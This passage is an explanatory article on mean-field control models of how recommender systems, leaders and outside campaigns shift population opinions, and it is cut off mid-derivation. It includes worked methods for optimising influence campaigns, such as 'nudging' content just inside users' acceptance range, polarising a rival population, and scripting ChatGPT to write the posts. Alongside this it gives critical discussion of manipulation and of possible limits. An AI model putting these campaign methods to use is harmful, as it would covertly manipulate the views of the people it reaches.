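# Mean-field control of opinions and preferences by recommender systems

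## How one system's influence on millions of users is modelled

A recommender system is software that selects what each user of a service sees next, such as a video, post, product or news story. A large platform runs one such system for all its users and adjusts the selections to their reactions. Mean-field control is a branch of mathematics for situations like this, where a single controller acts on a very large number of similar individuals. It represents the population as a distribution, the share of people holding each position. Researchers use it to calculate how far one policy can move that distribution and how much intervention this takes.

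The theory's components are older than the platforms. The social psychologist John French published a model of opinion change by averaging in 1956, and Robert Abelson asked in the 1960s why real groups stay divided when such models predict agreement. Control engineers began working on the subject much later, and the models have included recommender systems only in the last decade or so.

### The closed loop

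A recommender and its users form a closed loop. The system shows a user something, the user reacts and perhaps changes a little, and the system records the reaction and uses it to choose what to show next.

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, model how a recommender system influences users' opinions through endless video feeds like TikTok's. Each user has an opinion between −1 (full rejection of some statement) and 1 (full support), and each piece of content has a fixed stance on the same scale. In each round, the system shows every user one item. The user watches some fraction of it and likes it, dislikes it or does neither, depending on their opinion. Watching shifts that opinion. The system then scores items by combining the user's past reactions and watching time with each item's popularity among other users, and picks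 the next item at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be chosen.

An early version, *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), models one user and two kinds of article, one at each extreme. In typical runs, one kind ends up in a clear majority. According to Davidson and Ye, the recommendations made the user's opinion more extreme, which led to more clicks, which reinforced the same recommendations. Their own simulations, with many users, gave more mixed results. Populations that began near neutral were more prone to polarise, those already polarised did not polarise further, and giving weight to viral content lowered polarisation. Because all these users were simulated, the results show what the loop can do under stated assumptions, not what any real feed has done.

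The feedback loop also makes click data hard to interpret. A click depends on the user's prior preferences, what the system offered, and how earlier offers affected the user, and the click log does not separate the three. The system also has no direct access to users' opinions. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) treats opinions as private, and the recommender receives only a reward that increases as the recommendation gets closer to the user's opinion.

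Two quantities can change in the loop. An opinion is a person's position on an issue. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, describe it as a cognitive orientation towards some object, represented mathematically by a number or a list of numbers. A preference is how much a person values each kind of content, usually written as a vector, such as 0.9 for cooking, 0.2 for football and 0.5 for politics. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) gives every user such a vector, with one value between 0 and 1 per item, but calls it an "opinion". The distinction matters in practice because clicks are better evidence of preferences than of opinions. For example, someone who is firmly against a vaccine can be very fond of videos about it.

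### Three rules of opinion change

In a three-person example, Ada, Ben and Cleo have opinions 0, 0.3 and 0.9. Ben knows Ada and Cleo, who do not know each other.

Under the DeGroot rule, which generalises French's, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the current opinions of the people he or she listens to:

$$x_i(k+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k),\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1.$$

If Ben weighs all three opinions equally, including his own, he moves to (0 + 0.3 + 0.9)/3 = 0.4. Ada and Cleo each split their attention evenly between themselves and Ben. If they all keep updating this way, their opinions converge on one value. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate that, for this network, the starting opinions of Ada, Ben and Cleo have weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 in that value, so the group ends at about 0.39. French called these weights social power, and Ben has the most because he is in the middle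 of the network. If Ada and Cleo never change their opinions, however, Ben ends exactly halfway between them wherever he began, so a few stubborn people can determine the opinions of everyone who listens to them.

Averaging has the defect that Abelson noticed. In a connected group it nearly always ends in consensus, and real groups often do not. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule repairs this with anchoring, a permanent pull towards a person's own starting opinion:

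$$x_i(k+1)=\lambda_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k)+(1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0).$$

The number λ is the person's susceptibility to others. With λ = 0.5, Ben moves to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, and his original opinion of 0.3 continues to influence him at every later step. Experiments with small and medium-sized groups support this rule, while most competing rules lack such support. However, the evidence from discussion groups applies only partly to platforms.

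Bounded confidence is another answer to Abelson. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, people average only over opinions within a distance d of their own. With d = 0.4, Ben and Ada count each other's opinions but not Cleo's, so both move to (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15. Cleo stays at 0.9, and the process stops there because the two remaining opinions are more than 0.4 apart. The model always stops after finitely many steps, with any two people either in full agreement or more than d apart.

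Widening the confidence range, so that people tolerate more distant opinions, does not always reduce the number of opinion clusters. In *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*, Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018) simulated 100 people with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1. A range of 0.05 left seven clusters and a range of 0.25 left one, but raising the range from 0.11 to 0.12 increased the count from three to four.

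The choice among these rules largely determines how powerful a recommender appears. Slight but steady pressure is enough to move DeGroot users, because they have no attachment to their initial opinions. Anchored users return to their earlier opinions when the pressure ends, and users with bounded confidence ignore messages too far from their current opinions.

### From N equations to one distribution

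Now let there be N users and a system that pushes on them. Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), in *Speaking of Opinions*, a review of the field, write one equation per user, with a term for the pull of other people and a control u. With noise added, to stand for everything else that happens in a person's life, the equation for user i is

$$dX_i=\Big[\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi(X_j-X_i)(X_j-X_i)+u(X_i,t)\Big]dt+\sigma\,dB_i .$$

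The function φ sets how strongly two people attract each other at a given distance between their opinions. If φ is constant, everyone moves towards the average opinion of the whole population. If φ drops to zero beyond some distance, the model is a bounded-confidence model. The control u(x,t) is the push the system gives at time t to users whose opinion is x. Each B is an independent source of random noise, and σ sets the size of that noise.

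With a million users, the model has a million coupled equations. *Modeling opinion polarization on social media* (Franceschi, Pareschi and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard method to simplify them.

1. The sum over other users does not depend on who they are, only on how many stand where. One can therefore compute it from the histogram of opinions.

2. Each user contributes only 1/N to anyone else's movement. Users who start out independent thus stay almost independent when N is large. The proof that this holds in the limit goes by the name *propagation of chaos*, as *The fractal geometry of opinion formation* (2026) explains. By the law of large numbers the jagged, random histogram then settles on a smooth density μ(x,t) that is not random at all.

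3. A single typical user now represents everybody. He or she feels the pull of the density, $P_\mu(x)=\int\phi(y-x)(y-x)\,\mu(y,t)\,dy$, and not the pull of named others:

$$dX=[P_\mu(X)+u(X,t)]\,dt+\sigma\,dB .$$

The density μ in this equation must be the probability distribution of X itself.

4. To find how μ moves, take any smooth function g and follow the average of g(X). Over a short time dt it changes by the average of $g'(X)(P_\mu+u)+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}g''(X)$, times dt. Writing the averages as integrals against μ, and integrating by parts to shift the derivatives from g onto μ, gives the Fokker-Planck equation:

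$$\partial_t\mu+\partial_x\big[(P_\mu+u)\,\mu\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\partial_{xx}\mu .$$

The term ∂ₜμ is the rate at which the share of people near x grows or shrinks. The bracket is the flow of people along the opinion axis, to which peers contribute $P_\mu$ and the recommender contributes u. The share rises where more people arrive than leave. The right-hand side is the noise, which flattens peaks in the distribution and fills gaps. A boundary condition keeps everyone inside the permitted range of opinions. Anchoring complicates the model slightly because it requires tracking the joint distribution of present and starting opinions.

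If we set φ = 1 and ignore the boundaries, then without control the mean opinion stays constant and the variance settles at σ²/2, where the noise exactly offsets the mutual attraction. For σ = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.14. If the system pulls everyone towards a target with strength c, so that u = c(target − x), the mean approaches the target at rate c and the variance falls to σ²/(2(1 + c)). With c = 1 and the same σ, the standard deviation drops to 0.10, so the system makes opinions more uniform as well as moving them towards the target.

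Other choices of φ give populations that are harder to steer. For noisy bounded confidence, *Well-Posedness of the Limiting Equation of a Noisy Consensus Model* (2015) proves that the Fokker-Planck equation has a well-behaved solution for all time. This is not guaranteed when the drift depends on the solution. In *Noisy Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (2015), Wang, Li and colleagues found that people gather in clusters when the noise is low, and that these clusters dissolve abruptly as the noise level rises past a threshold.

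The form of the noise also affects how opinions are distributed. In Franceschi and colleagues' model, everyone is drawn towards the average opinion, and the noise vanishes at either end of the opinion scale. When the noise is strong relative to that pull, the population gathers at the extremes. Combined with a sub-model of how false news spreads, the model reproduced the two-humped distribution of sentiment about Covid-19 vaccination in Italian Telegram groups. The fit is good, but bounded confidence also produces a two-humped distribution, so we cannot identify the mechanism from the shape alone.

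### Why a large population is easier to predict, and when it is not

Suppose opinions lie on a scale from −1 to 1, and each user's opinion has an independent random component with standard deviation 1. An individual's opinion is then almost unpredictable, but the standard error of the mean of N users is only 1/√N, which is 0.1 for a hundred users and 0.001 for a million. A platform with a million users may therefore be able to forecast their average opinion to about three decimal places. This makes the mean-field description useful to a controller, who can plan almost as if the population were deterministic.

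The argument depends on users' random components being independent, but a news event can affect many users at once. If the random components of any two users have a correlation of 0.01, the error in the mean never falls below about 0.1 standard deviations of a single user's component, however many users there are.

Influential users cause a similar problem. Wang and Liang (2020), in *Robust Mean Field Social Control Problems*, state that one individual's effect on another must be negligible, while the effect of the whole population is not. A celebrity who supplies a tenth of what everyone takes in violates this requirement. A random change of size 1 in the celebrity's own opinion moves the whole population by 0.1, and the law of large numbers does not average it out.

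Sparse networks are another exception. Someone who follows 20 accounts averages over only 20 people, with an error of 1/√20, or about 0.22, even if the platform has a billion users. The assumption that everyone meets everyone therefore suits the group chats that Franceschi and colleagues studied but fits a feed built from followed accounts poorly.

Modellers can adapt the mean-field approach to account for differences in users' influence and connections. They can treat a celebrity as a separate "major player" with its own equation. They can also divide the population into groups and describe the strength of contact between any two with a graphon, a function that represents a network with infinitely many users. A third option is to extend the distribution. *Control of kinetic opinion dynamics in popularity-adaptive social networks* (2025) tracks the share of people with each combination of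 opinion and number of contacts, so that well-connected people can have more influence. All three methods make the equations harder to solve, and none helps much with a feed that draws on a handful of friends.

### The control problem

Four ingredients turn the description into a problem of control: a distribution μ, a control u, a running cost ℓ and a horizon T. The controller looks for the policy that solves

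$$\min_u\ \int_0^T \ell(\mu_t,u_t)\,dt+G(\mu_T),$$

where μ obeys the Fokker-Planck equation under that policy, and G is an optional charge for where the population stands at the end. Estrada and colleagues give the usual example, with a target opinion $x_d$ and no final charge:

$$\int_0^T\Big[\tfrac12\int(x-x_d)^2\mu\,dx+\tfrac{\nu}{2}\int u^2\mu\,dx\Big]dt .$$

The first part is the population's squared distance from the target. The second is the expense of pushing the population, for instance through advertising, at a price ν. For a platform whose income depends on engagement, ℓ would be the negative of clicks or viewing time, and the model would not need a target opinion.

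The same review shows that for any starting opinions, any continuous φ between 0 and 1 and any target, some control brings the entire population to consensus on that target. This is possible because u adds directly to the speed at which each user's opinion moves, separately for each user and regardless of the user's own view, so the controller can cancel the influence of peers and move everyone to the target. No platform has this power, because platforms act through content, which people discount. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) therefore gives a recommendation a weight that falls along a bell curve as its distance from the user's opinion grows. Other models require the controller to send everyone the same message, let it reach only a few leaders, or let it alter who meets whom but not what they think. Results about the power of recommenders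 depend more on how the controller is restricted than on almost anything else in the model.

### One planner or many

Mean-field control is easily confused with mean-field games because both use the same distribution μ. In mean-field control, a planner chooses a policy to optimize a single objective and accounts for how changing the policy changes μ. A mean-field game has no planner, and each user chooses the course that is best for them, taking μ as given. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no user gains by changing course alone and μ is the distribution that all the users' choices produce.

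People choosing for themselves and a planner choosing for them can reach different outcomes even when nobody has bad intentions. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the Friedkin-Johnsen rule can be read as a game in which each person dislikes both disagreeing with others and departing from their own starting opinion. Suppose two people start at 0 and 1, listen only to each other, and give both dislikes equal weight. Left to themselves, they settle at 1/3 and 2/3. If each person's discomfort is half the sum of the two squared distances, their total discomfort is 0.22. A planner minimising that total would put them at 0.4 and 0.6, where it is 0.20. The results differ because each person, in deciding how far to move, ignores that moving also spares the other some disagreement.

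That planner is benevolent because it minimises the users' own costs. In the social control problems of Wang and Liang, for example, all agents cooperate to reduce the sum of their costs. The same mathematics applies to a platform whose cost function ℓ has nothing to do with its users' welfare, so "optimal" in this literature means optimal for whoever chose ℓ. Most of the control models also assume that users respond to influence but never anticipate it, which is a serious simplification wherever people know that an algorithm is trying to influence them.

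### Measuring change, and telling influence from manipulation

One way to measure how much a recommender has changed people is to compare the distribution of their opinions before and after, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the least average movement that would turn one distribution into the other. For opinions on a line, it is easy to compute by sorting both sets, pairing them in order from the lowest up, and averaging the gaps. Another way is to follow each person and average the distances they actually moved.

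Suppose one user's opinion moves from 0 to 0.6 while another's moves from 0.4 to 0.2. The average individual movement is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4. Sorted, the two opinions were (0, 0.4) before and are (0.2, 0.6) after, so the Wasserstein distance between the distributions is 0.2. This distance can never exceed the average individual movement, and it can be zero even when everyone has moved, as when two people trade places. Opinion polls that draw a new sample each time can measure only the change in the distribution. Measuring individual movement requires questioning the same people again, and attributing it to the recommender also requires knowing how they would have moved without it.

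Neither figure measures manipulation. Estrada and colleagues use that word for any control that steers a population towards a target, which is convenient in mathematics but too broad for judging a platform. It would cover a health service that openly campaigns for vaccination, because the service has a target opinion and a budget. The word is better kept for influence that serves the system's objective in a way the person does not know of or would reject. By this definition, the campaign influences but does not manipulate people who know what it is and do not object. A recommender that maximises viewing time has no target opinion, but it may still manipulate its users if it gains by shifting their views or tastes in a direction they would refuse if they saw it.

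In the Fokker-Planck equation, the same u(x,t) may describe a service that users signed up for or one that works without their knowledge. Telling the two apart requires finding out what users know and what they would accept, which the equation does not include.

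## Steering everyone with one broadcast message

The simplest controller pushes the whole population towards a single target opinion, and its objective does not include clicks. This describes a state information campaign better than a commercial feed, but it is a useful first case because the controller's reach is limited even before engagement complicates the objective.

### Moving the average

Suppose the controller cares only about the population's mean opinion m and can move it directly, so that m′ = u, where u is the push. With a target x_d, it minimises

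$$\int_0^\infty\big[(m-x_d)^2+\kappa u^2\big]\,dt ,$$

where κ is the price of effort. Let y = m − x_d be the gap. Since both costs are quadratic, the least total cost starting from a gap y has the form py² for some number p. On the best path, the cost paid at each instant equals the fall in the cost still to come, and any other push does worse. In symbols,

$$0=\min_u\big[y^2+\kappa u^2+2p\,y\,u\big].$$

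The minimum lies at u = −py/κ. Substituting it back gives y²(1 − p²/κ) = 0, so p = √κ and the best control is

$$u=-\frac{m-x_d}{\sqrt{\kappa}} .$$

With κ = 4 and an initial gap of 1, the push is always half the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks as $e^{-t/2}$ and halves every 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 time units. The total penalty is √4 × 1² = 2, half from distance and half from effort. Pushing twice as hard or half as hard at every gap raises the total only to 2.5.

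Without anchoring, any push proportional to the gap, however weak, closes it in the end, and the effort then falls to zero.

Anchoring changes both results. Suppose the mean also returns towards its starting value m₀ at rate a, so that m′ = u − a(m − m₀), with m₀ = 0, x_d = 1, a = 0.5 and κ = 4. To hold the mean at the target, the controller must now push with force 0.5 indefinitely. The effort penalty is then 4 × 0.5² = 1 per unit of time, the same as the distance penalty for leaving everyone at 0. The best long-run policy is to hold the mean at 0.5, where the distance and effort penalties are 0.25 each. When the pushing stops, the mean drifts back towards 0, halving every 1.39 time units. A survey on the last day of a campaign would therefore overstate the campaign's lasting effect.

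### Writing the control into each conversation

The mean opinion doesn't show how opinions are spread around it. *Kinetic description of optimal control problems and applications to opinion consensus* (Albi, Herty and Pareschi, 2014) follows the whole distribution, starting from N people with opinions between −1 and 1 who influence one another. The controller adds the same push u(t) to everyone and minimises the usual quadratic objective, which penalises distance from a target opinion and, with weight ν, the size of the push.

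An exact solution needs a second set of equations, solved backwards from the final time, and for large N the computation becomes unmanageable. Albi and colleagues therefore use model predictive control, with the controller's horizon shortened to a single step of length Δt. The controller picks the push that is best for this step alone, applies it, observes the new opinions and starts again.

They then apply the same idea to two people at a time, as the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann described a gas through collisions between pairs of molecules. Hence the name Boltzmann-type control. Take two people with opinions x and y who are equally open to each other. Their conversation brings them closer together but leaves their average unchanged, so the controller only has to decide how far to shift that average. Setting the derivative of the one-step cost to zero gives a shift, for both of them, of

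$$\beta\Big(x_d-\frac{x+y}{2}\Big),\qquad \beta=\frac{\Delta t^2}{\nu+\Delta t^2}.$$

For example, if the two opinions are 0.2 and 0.6, the target is 1, Δt = 0.5 and ν = 0.75, then β = 0.25. The conversation moves the pair to 0.3 and 0.5, and the control adds 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 to each, for final opinions of 0.45 and 0.65.

The last step is to make each meeting weaker and meetings more frequent, in proportion. The price ν has to shrink at the same rate, because a controller that looks only one tiny step ahead sees almost no benefit from pushing and would otherwise do nothing. What remains fixed is the ratio ν̄ = 2ν/Δt. Averaging over everyone a person might meet gives a Fokker-Planck equation:

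$$\partial_t\mu+\partial_x\Big[\Big(P_\mu+\frac{4}{\bar\nu}\Big(x_d-\frac{x+m}{2}\Big)\Big)\mu\Big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\partial_{xx}\big[(1-x^2)^2\mu\big].$$

The factor (1 − x²)² makes the noise vanish at the ends of the scale. If everyone is equally open to everyone else, the mean obeys m′ = (4/ν̄)(x_d − m), where ν̄ sets the penalty on effort. The mean therefore reaches the target x_d whatever the penalty, but more slowly when the penalty is larger. Because the penalty had to shrink along with the step, ν̄ does not correspond to an amount of money that a real campaign might spend.

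Albi and colleagues also solve for the steady state. For a target of 0 it is

$$\mu_\infty(x)\propto\frac{1}{(1-x^2)^2}\exp\Big\{-\frac{1+2/\bar\nu}{\sigma^2(1-x^2)}\Big\}.$$

With strong noise (σ² = 5) and no control, the population is polarised, and this density has two peaks, at about ±0.95. As the control penalty ν̄ decreases, the peaks move inwards. Once ν̄ falls below 2/9, they merge into one, and the population is concentrated around the target.

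This result depends on the pairwise shortcut, because the push in the Fokker-Planck equation varies with a person's own opinion x. A true broadcast pushes everyone equally, so it can move the distribution of opinions along the scale but cannot narrow it. Albi and colleagues also derive this version, and its control term is (4/ν̄)(x_d − m), which disappears as soon as the mean m reaches the target x_d. In the example with σ² = 5, the population would keep its two peaks near ±0.95, and hardly anyone would hold the target opinion of 0 even though the mean was exactly 0.

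Their simulations add two populations that are harder to steer. In the first, people move away from one another's opinions, and the controller must move the mean from 0 to 0.5 in two time units. At ν̄ = 10 the mean ends 0.34 short of the target, compared with 0.22 if people were attracted to one another's opinions. At ν̄ = 1 it ends within 0.002 of the target. In the second population, people have bounded confidence, meaning that they ignore anyone whose opinion is more than 0.2 from their own. A heavy penalty on control (ν = 5000) leaves three clusters of opinion, while a light one (ν = 5) lets the controller gather everyone around the target. This success is much less surprising given that people in the simulation respond to the controller at any distance.

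### Planning to the end of the period

*Mean field control hierarchy* (Albi, Choi and colleagues, 2016) compares controllers that look only one step ahead with the exact optimum, to measure how much they lose by it. The controller is a government that steers a population too large to handle person by person. Its push u(x,t) can differ by opinion, which makes it more powerful than a broadcaster. It faces the same two penalties over a period T.

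The optimum has to satisfy two equations together. One is the Fokker-Planck equation, which runs forwards from the known distribution at the start. The other runs backwards. It concerns ψ(x,t), the cost that a person with opinion x will add between time t and the end of the period:

$$-\partial_t\psi=\tfrac12(x-x_d)^2+\tfrac{\nu}{2}u^2+(P_\mu+u)\,\partial_x\psi+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\partial_{xx}\psi+R,\qquad \psi(x,T)=0 .$$

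The first two terms are the costs of the present moment. The next two account for where the person is heading. The term R is the integral of φ(x−y)(x−y)∂ᵧψ(y,t)μ(y,t) over y, and it counts the person's effect on everyone else's future cost. It is what separates this problem from steering millions of unconnected individuals, since moving a person also moves those who listen to them. The best push then points in the direction in which the future cost falls:

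$$u=-\frac{1}{\nu}\,\partial_x\psi .$$

(Some signs and a factor of ½ are different in the paper, apparently by mistake.) Neither equation can be solved alone, because the forward one needs u and the backward one needs μ. The authors guess a control u, solve forwards for the distribution μ, solve backwards for ψ, update u and repeat until u stops changing, which takes only a few rounds.

The two controllers that need less computation work on pairs. One optimizes a single step ahead, while the other solves the two-person problem for the full period once, in advance, and applies the solution to every pair that meets. The test population has bounded confidence, with people influenced only by opinions within 0.15 of their own. Opinions start spread almost evenly from −1 to 1, the target is 0, and the weight on control effort is 2.5. Without control, the population splits into several clusters.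 The objective to be minimized is 0.557 under the exact control, 0.608 under the full-period pairwise control and 0.881 under the one-step control.

Planning ahead matters more here than modelling the whole crowd. Ignoring everyone outside the pair raises the cost functional by 9 per cent, and ignoring the future as well raises it by 58 per cent. The linear-quadratic example suggests why. The optimal push in that example is inversely proportional to the square root of the penalty on effort, whereas a one-step controller's push is inversely proportional to the penalty itself. The one-step controller therefore pushes too weakly when the penalty is large, and in this test it did reach consensus slowly.

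The exact method also requires too much computation to be practical once each person has more than about three opinions to track, and a recommender may keep hundreds of numbers per user. A controller of that size would have to rely on approximations. The 9 per cent figure suggests that a good approximation need not perform much worse, but it comes from a single test with one opinion per person, and the paper gives no general bound on the error.

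### Steering through leaders

Many campaigns cannot push people directly and instead recruit people whom others follow. In the model of Albi, Pareschi and Zanella (2018), in *Boltzmann type control of opinion consensus through leaders*, the control acts only on a group of leaders, who influence the followers. The leaders want to be close to the target, which the authors call radical behaviour, and also close to the followers' average opinion, which they call populistic. If q is the weight on the target and the followers listen equally at any distance, the two groups' means obey

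$$m_L'=b\big[q(x_d-m_L)+(1-q)(m_F-m_L)\big],\qquad m_F'=c\,(m_L-m_F),$$

where b and c are the speeds at which leaders and followers adjust.

For any q above zero, both means end at the target. With b = c = 1, both groups starting at 0 and a target of 1, purely radical leaders bring the followers halfway in 1.7 time units, while leaders who weigh the two aims equally need 3.0. Followers in these equations respond just as readily to a distant leader as to a close one, so staying close to them only slows the shift. Populism is meant to keep leaders from losing influence by straying too far from their followers, so it can help only where influence fades with distance.

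Leaders are not perfectly controllable either. In *Mean-field optimal control with stochastic leaders*, Zimper, Djurdjevac and colleagues (2026) give the leader random fluctuations and let the number of followers grow without bound. The leader's fluctuations do not average out, so even an infinite population moves unpredictably. The researchers prove that the best control for N followers still converges to the best control for the infinite population. The leader can therefore plan using the followers' distribution instead of tracking each follower.

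They test this on noisy bounded confidence, with 99 followers in two clusters and a leader that minimizes its squared distance from them plus its effort. The leader has no target opinion and seeks agreement at any point on the scale. When the noise is 0.05, most followers end in a single cluster. At 0.1 and 0.2, the final cluster is wider and holds fewer of them. The opinion scale is a circle, so someone who moves past one extreme arrives at the other. This suits the proof but doesn't fit a scale from full rejection to full support, which limits what the results imply about real opinions.

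Zimper and colleagues hope their work will help others detect and counter attempts to distort public opinion. It could, because an investigator who knows the best plan for a leader knows what to look for, but their algorithm is equally useful to the leader.

### Messages that people can reject

So far everyone has responded to the controller, however far away its position lay. The bell-curve model of Grünter and colleagues drops that assumption. Each person's next opinion combines the neighbours' average, with weight a, and the recommendation's contribution, with weight 1 − a. For a recommended position u and a person at x, that contribution is

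$$u\,e^{-\alpha(u-x)^2},$$

where a larger α means a narrower range of acceptance. The authors broadcast the same u to everyone for ever and examine what happens as u moves from 0 towards the target, 1. The quantity that grows is thus how extreme the recommended position is, and not the budget or the number of messages.

A population in agreement at ξ stays there if ξ equals the recommendation's contribution at ξ. One solution is always ξ = u, where everyone has adopted the recommendation. For α = 4 it is the only solution until u reaches 0.7835, where a fold bifurcation creates two more, one stable and one unstable. At u = 0.9, solving the equation numerically gives stable agreement at 0.9 and at about 0.05, with an unstable solution near 0.55 separating the starting opinions that lead to each. A population that begins in agreement at 0 therefore moves to 0.7 if the broadcaster recommends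 0.7, but only to about 0.05 if it recommends 0.9.

The bifurcation depends on the model's assumption that a rejected recommendation pulls people towards 0 rather than leaving their opinions unchanged. This pull is why, at u = 0.9, a population in agreement at 0.5 slides down to 0.05. If people who rejected a message kept their opinion, the bell curve would slow the broadcast down without creating a second resting place, since its weight is small for distant opinions but never zero. The bifurcation would disappear, but extreme messages would still work badly on distant audiences.

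Chen and Zaman (2025), in *Optimizing Influence Campaigns*, instead use bounded confidence, where users respond only to content within a distance ε of their own opinion. Users move towards that content at a speed proportional to the gap and to the posting rate. Suppose a user is at 0, the target is 1, ε is 0.3 and the speed equals the gap. A message fixed at 1 has no effect because it is out of range. A message kept 0.3 ahead of the user moves the user at speed 0.3, so after about 2.3 time units the user is at 0.7 and can be shown the target itself. Chen and Zaman call this nudging and use optimal control to compute how the content should shift over time.

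Their controller is an outside campaign with a few accounts, not the platform. It picks a fixed set of users for each account to target, then decides what each account posts. It can aim to raise the average opinion at the end of the campaign, or to reduce or increase the variance of opinions, which is their measure of polarisation. They note that a state might try to increase polarisation in a rival to weaken it. In simulations on real Twitter follower networks, nudging achieved all three aims and outperformed common methods that ignore bounded confidence. The users' reactions were simulated, so the result shows that a network's structure does not protect its members if they behave as the model assumes. They also wrote prompts with which ChatGPT turns a numerical opinion into a post, so writing the posts is no longer an obstacle to such a campaign.

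The same method can calm a population or divide it, depending only on the sign of one term in the objective. An observer who sees accounts posting views close to those of their readers cannot tell from this alone which is happening.

### If the controller's model is wrong

All these controllers rely on a known model of how opinions respond, but the linear-quadratic example requires little of this knowledge. If people are only half as persuadable as expected, so that m′ = 0.5u, the best rule is still u = −(m − x_d)/√κ. Each unit of effort achieves less, which favors less effort, but opinions also stay away from the target for longer, which favors more, and the two effects cancel out. The minimized objective rises from 2 to 4. A controller that keeps measuring opinions can therefore do well with a poor estimate of how persuadable people are.

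The rule fails when messages move opinions in the opposite direction from the one it assumes. Chen and Zaman cite field studies in which opposing messages backfired and moved people further away. With m′ = −0.5u, the gap doubles every 2.8 time units, and the controller pushes harder as the gap grows. Under bounded confidence, a campaign can also go wrong by misjudging the range within which a message still influences the user. If the true range is 0.3 and the campaign believes it is 0.2, the user moves at two-thirds of the possible speed. If the campaign believes it is 0.35 and posts that far ahead, the user does not move at all. Overestimating the range is much worse than underestimating it, so a sensible campaign that is unsure of the range would stay close to its audience's views.

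To check the result, the platform also needs to measure opinions, but it observes only reactions such as clicks. If the mean opinion estimated from clicks is 0.2 closer to the target than the true mean, the controller stops while the true mean is still 0.2 short.

Like most control models, these assume passive users. Chen and Zaman come closest to modeling a reaction by capping how many users each account targets and how often it posts, because users block accounts that look like bots. But these caps are fixed and known to the campaign in advance, and no user becomes warier with experience.

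### Which limits would bind

The effect of a cap on effort depends heavily on anchoring. If a rule limits the push to 0.1, a controller facing no anchoring can still close a gap of 1, but needs at least 10 time units. With an anchoring rate of 0.5, it can never hold the mean more than 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 from where people started. Since experiments with discussion groups support anchoring, such a cap is probably more effective than the consensus models imply, at least for opinions people already hold. On a new subject, where people have no earlier opinion to return to, it would only slow the controller down. Albi, Herty and Pareschi begin with bounds on the push, to represent limited money and media access, but drop them to obtain their explicit formulas. The penalty on effort is then the only restraint, and in their basic model no penalty is large enough to keep the mean from its target.

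Under bounded confidence, limiting how often an account may reach the same person also limits how fast it can shift that person's opinion. In the nudging example, no message can move the user faster than 0.3 per time unit, and halving the posting rate halves that maximum speed. The limit has to apply to the whole campaign, because ten accounts could target the same user while each stays within it.

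Banning extreme messages is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In Grünter and colleagues' model, a rule against recommending anything above 0.7 would stop the broadcaster from sending messages too extreme to persuade, and so help it move a neutral population much further. The rule would barely affect a nudging campaign until its last stage. Limits on tailoring look more promising. Without tailoring, a push cannot gather a divided population around a target, and no single message can be close enough to the views of people who disagree with one another to influence them all.

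## Steering by choosing whose posts are seen

A platform can shift opinions without writing or inserting any messages, by choosing which users' posts reach which other users. In an early model of this, Perra and Rocha (2019), in *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, used a filter that chose which opinions each user saw, either at random, by time, or according to the user's current opinion. Their filters followed fixed rules, while more recent work treats the filter as a control and studies which rule a platform would choose to produce a particular distribution of opinions.

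### Opinion change as a table of probabilities

Much of this work uses SCARDO (Stochastic Conditional ARranged Discrete Opinions), a model that Ivan Kozitsin and colleagues in Moscow have developed since 2022. Each person holds one of a few opinions, such as support for one of two parties. At each step, a randomly chosen person sees the opinion of one of their contacts. A table gives the probability $p_{slk}$ that someone with opinion s who sees opinion l ends up with opinion k.

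Depending on its entries, the table can represent copying, bounded confidence or a tendency to move away from opposing views. It can also come from data. Gezha and Kozitsin (2026), in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, give one estimated from an online social network, with these chances of switching to the other opinion:

| Current opinion | After seeing opinion 1 | After seeing opinion 2 |
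|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 4.9% |

People seldom switch opinions, and they switch more often after seeing the opposing view. Some also switch after seeing their own view, which could not happen in a pure averaging model.

The ranking algorithm filters contacts before the table is applied. In the original model, it blocked a contact with a fixed probability if the two opinions were too far apart. Kozitsin (2022), in *Modeling Opinion Dynamics*, let that probability depend on both people's opinions and other attributes, which together define a person's type. In his example with two opinions and two age groups, people who match on both always communicate. Those who differ only in age communicate 80 per cent of the time, those who differ only in opinion 60 per cent, and those who differ in both 40 per cent.

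Let $\Delta_{sl}$ be the probability that the platform lets a person with opinion s see a post from someone with opinion l, so that it blocks the contact with probability $1-\Delta_{sl}$. With one type of user and everyone in contact with everyone, the share $y_a$ of people with opinion a follows

$$\frac{dy_a}{d\tau}=\sum_{s,l}y_s\,y_l\,\Delta_{sl}\,p_{sla}-y_a\sum_l y_l\,\Delta_{al}.$$

At each step, the recipient has opinion s and the source has opinion l with probability $y_sy_l$. The contact goes ahead with probability $\Delta_{sl}$, and the recipient then holds opinion a with probability $p_{sla}$. The first sum counts everyone who holds opinion a after a contact, including those who already held it, and the second subtracts everyone who held opinion a before a contact. One contact changes each opinion's share by at most 1/N. If one unit of time contains N steps, the randomness averages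 out as N grows, leaving one ordinary differential equation per opinion.

The 2026 version has one equation for each combination of opinion and type. Some types can be more active than others, and the network comes from a stochastic block model, in which the chance of a tie between two people depends only on their types.

### Hiding half the contacts in one direction

All numbers in this example are invented. Opinion 1 has 40 per cent of the population and opinion 2 has 60 per cent. A supporter of opinion 2 who sees a post from the other camp converts with probability 0.08, while a supporter of opinion 1 converts with probability 0.12. Posts from one's own camp change nothing. The equation reduces to

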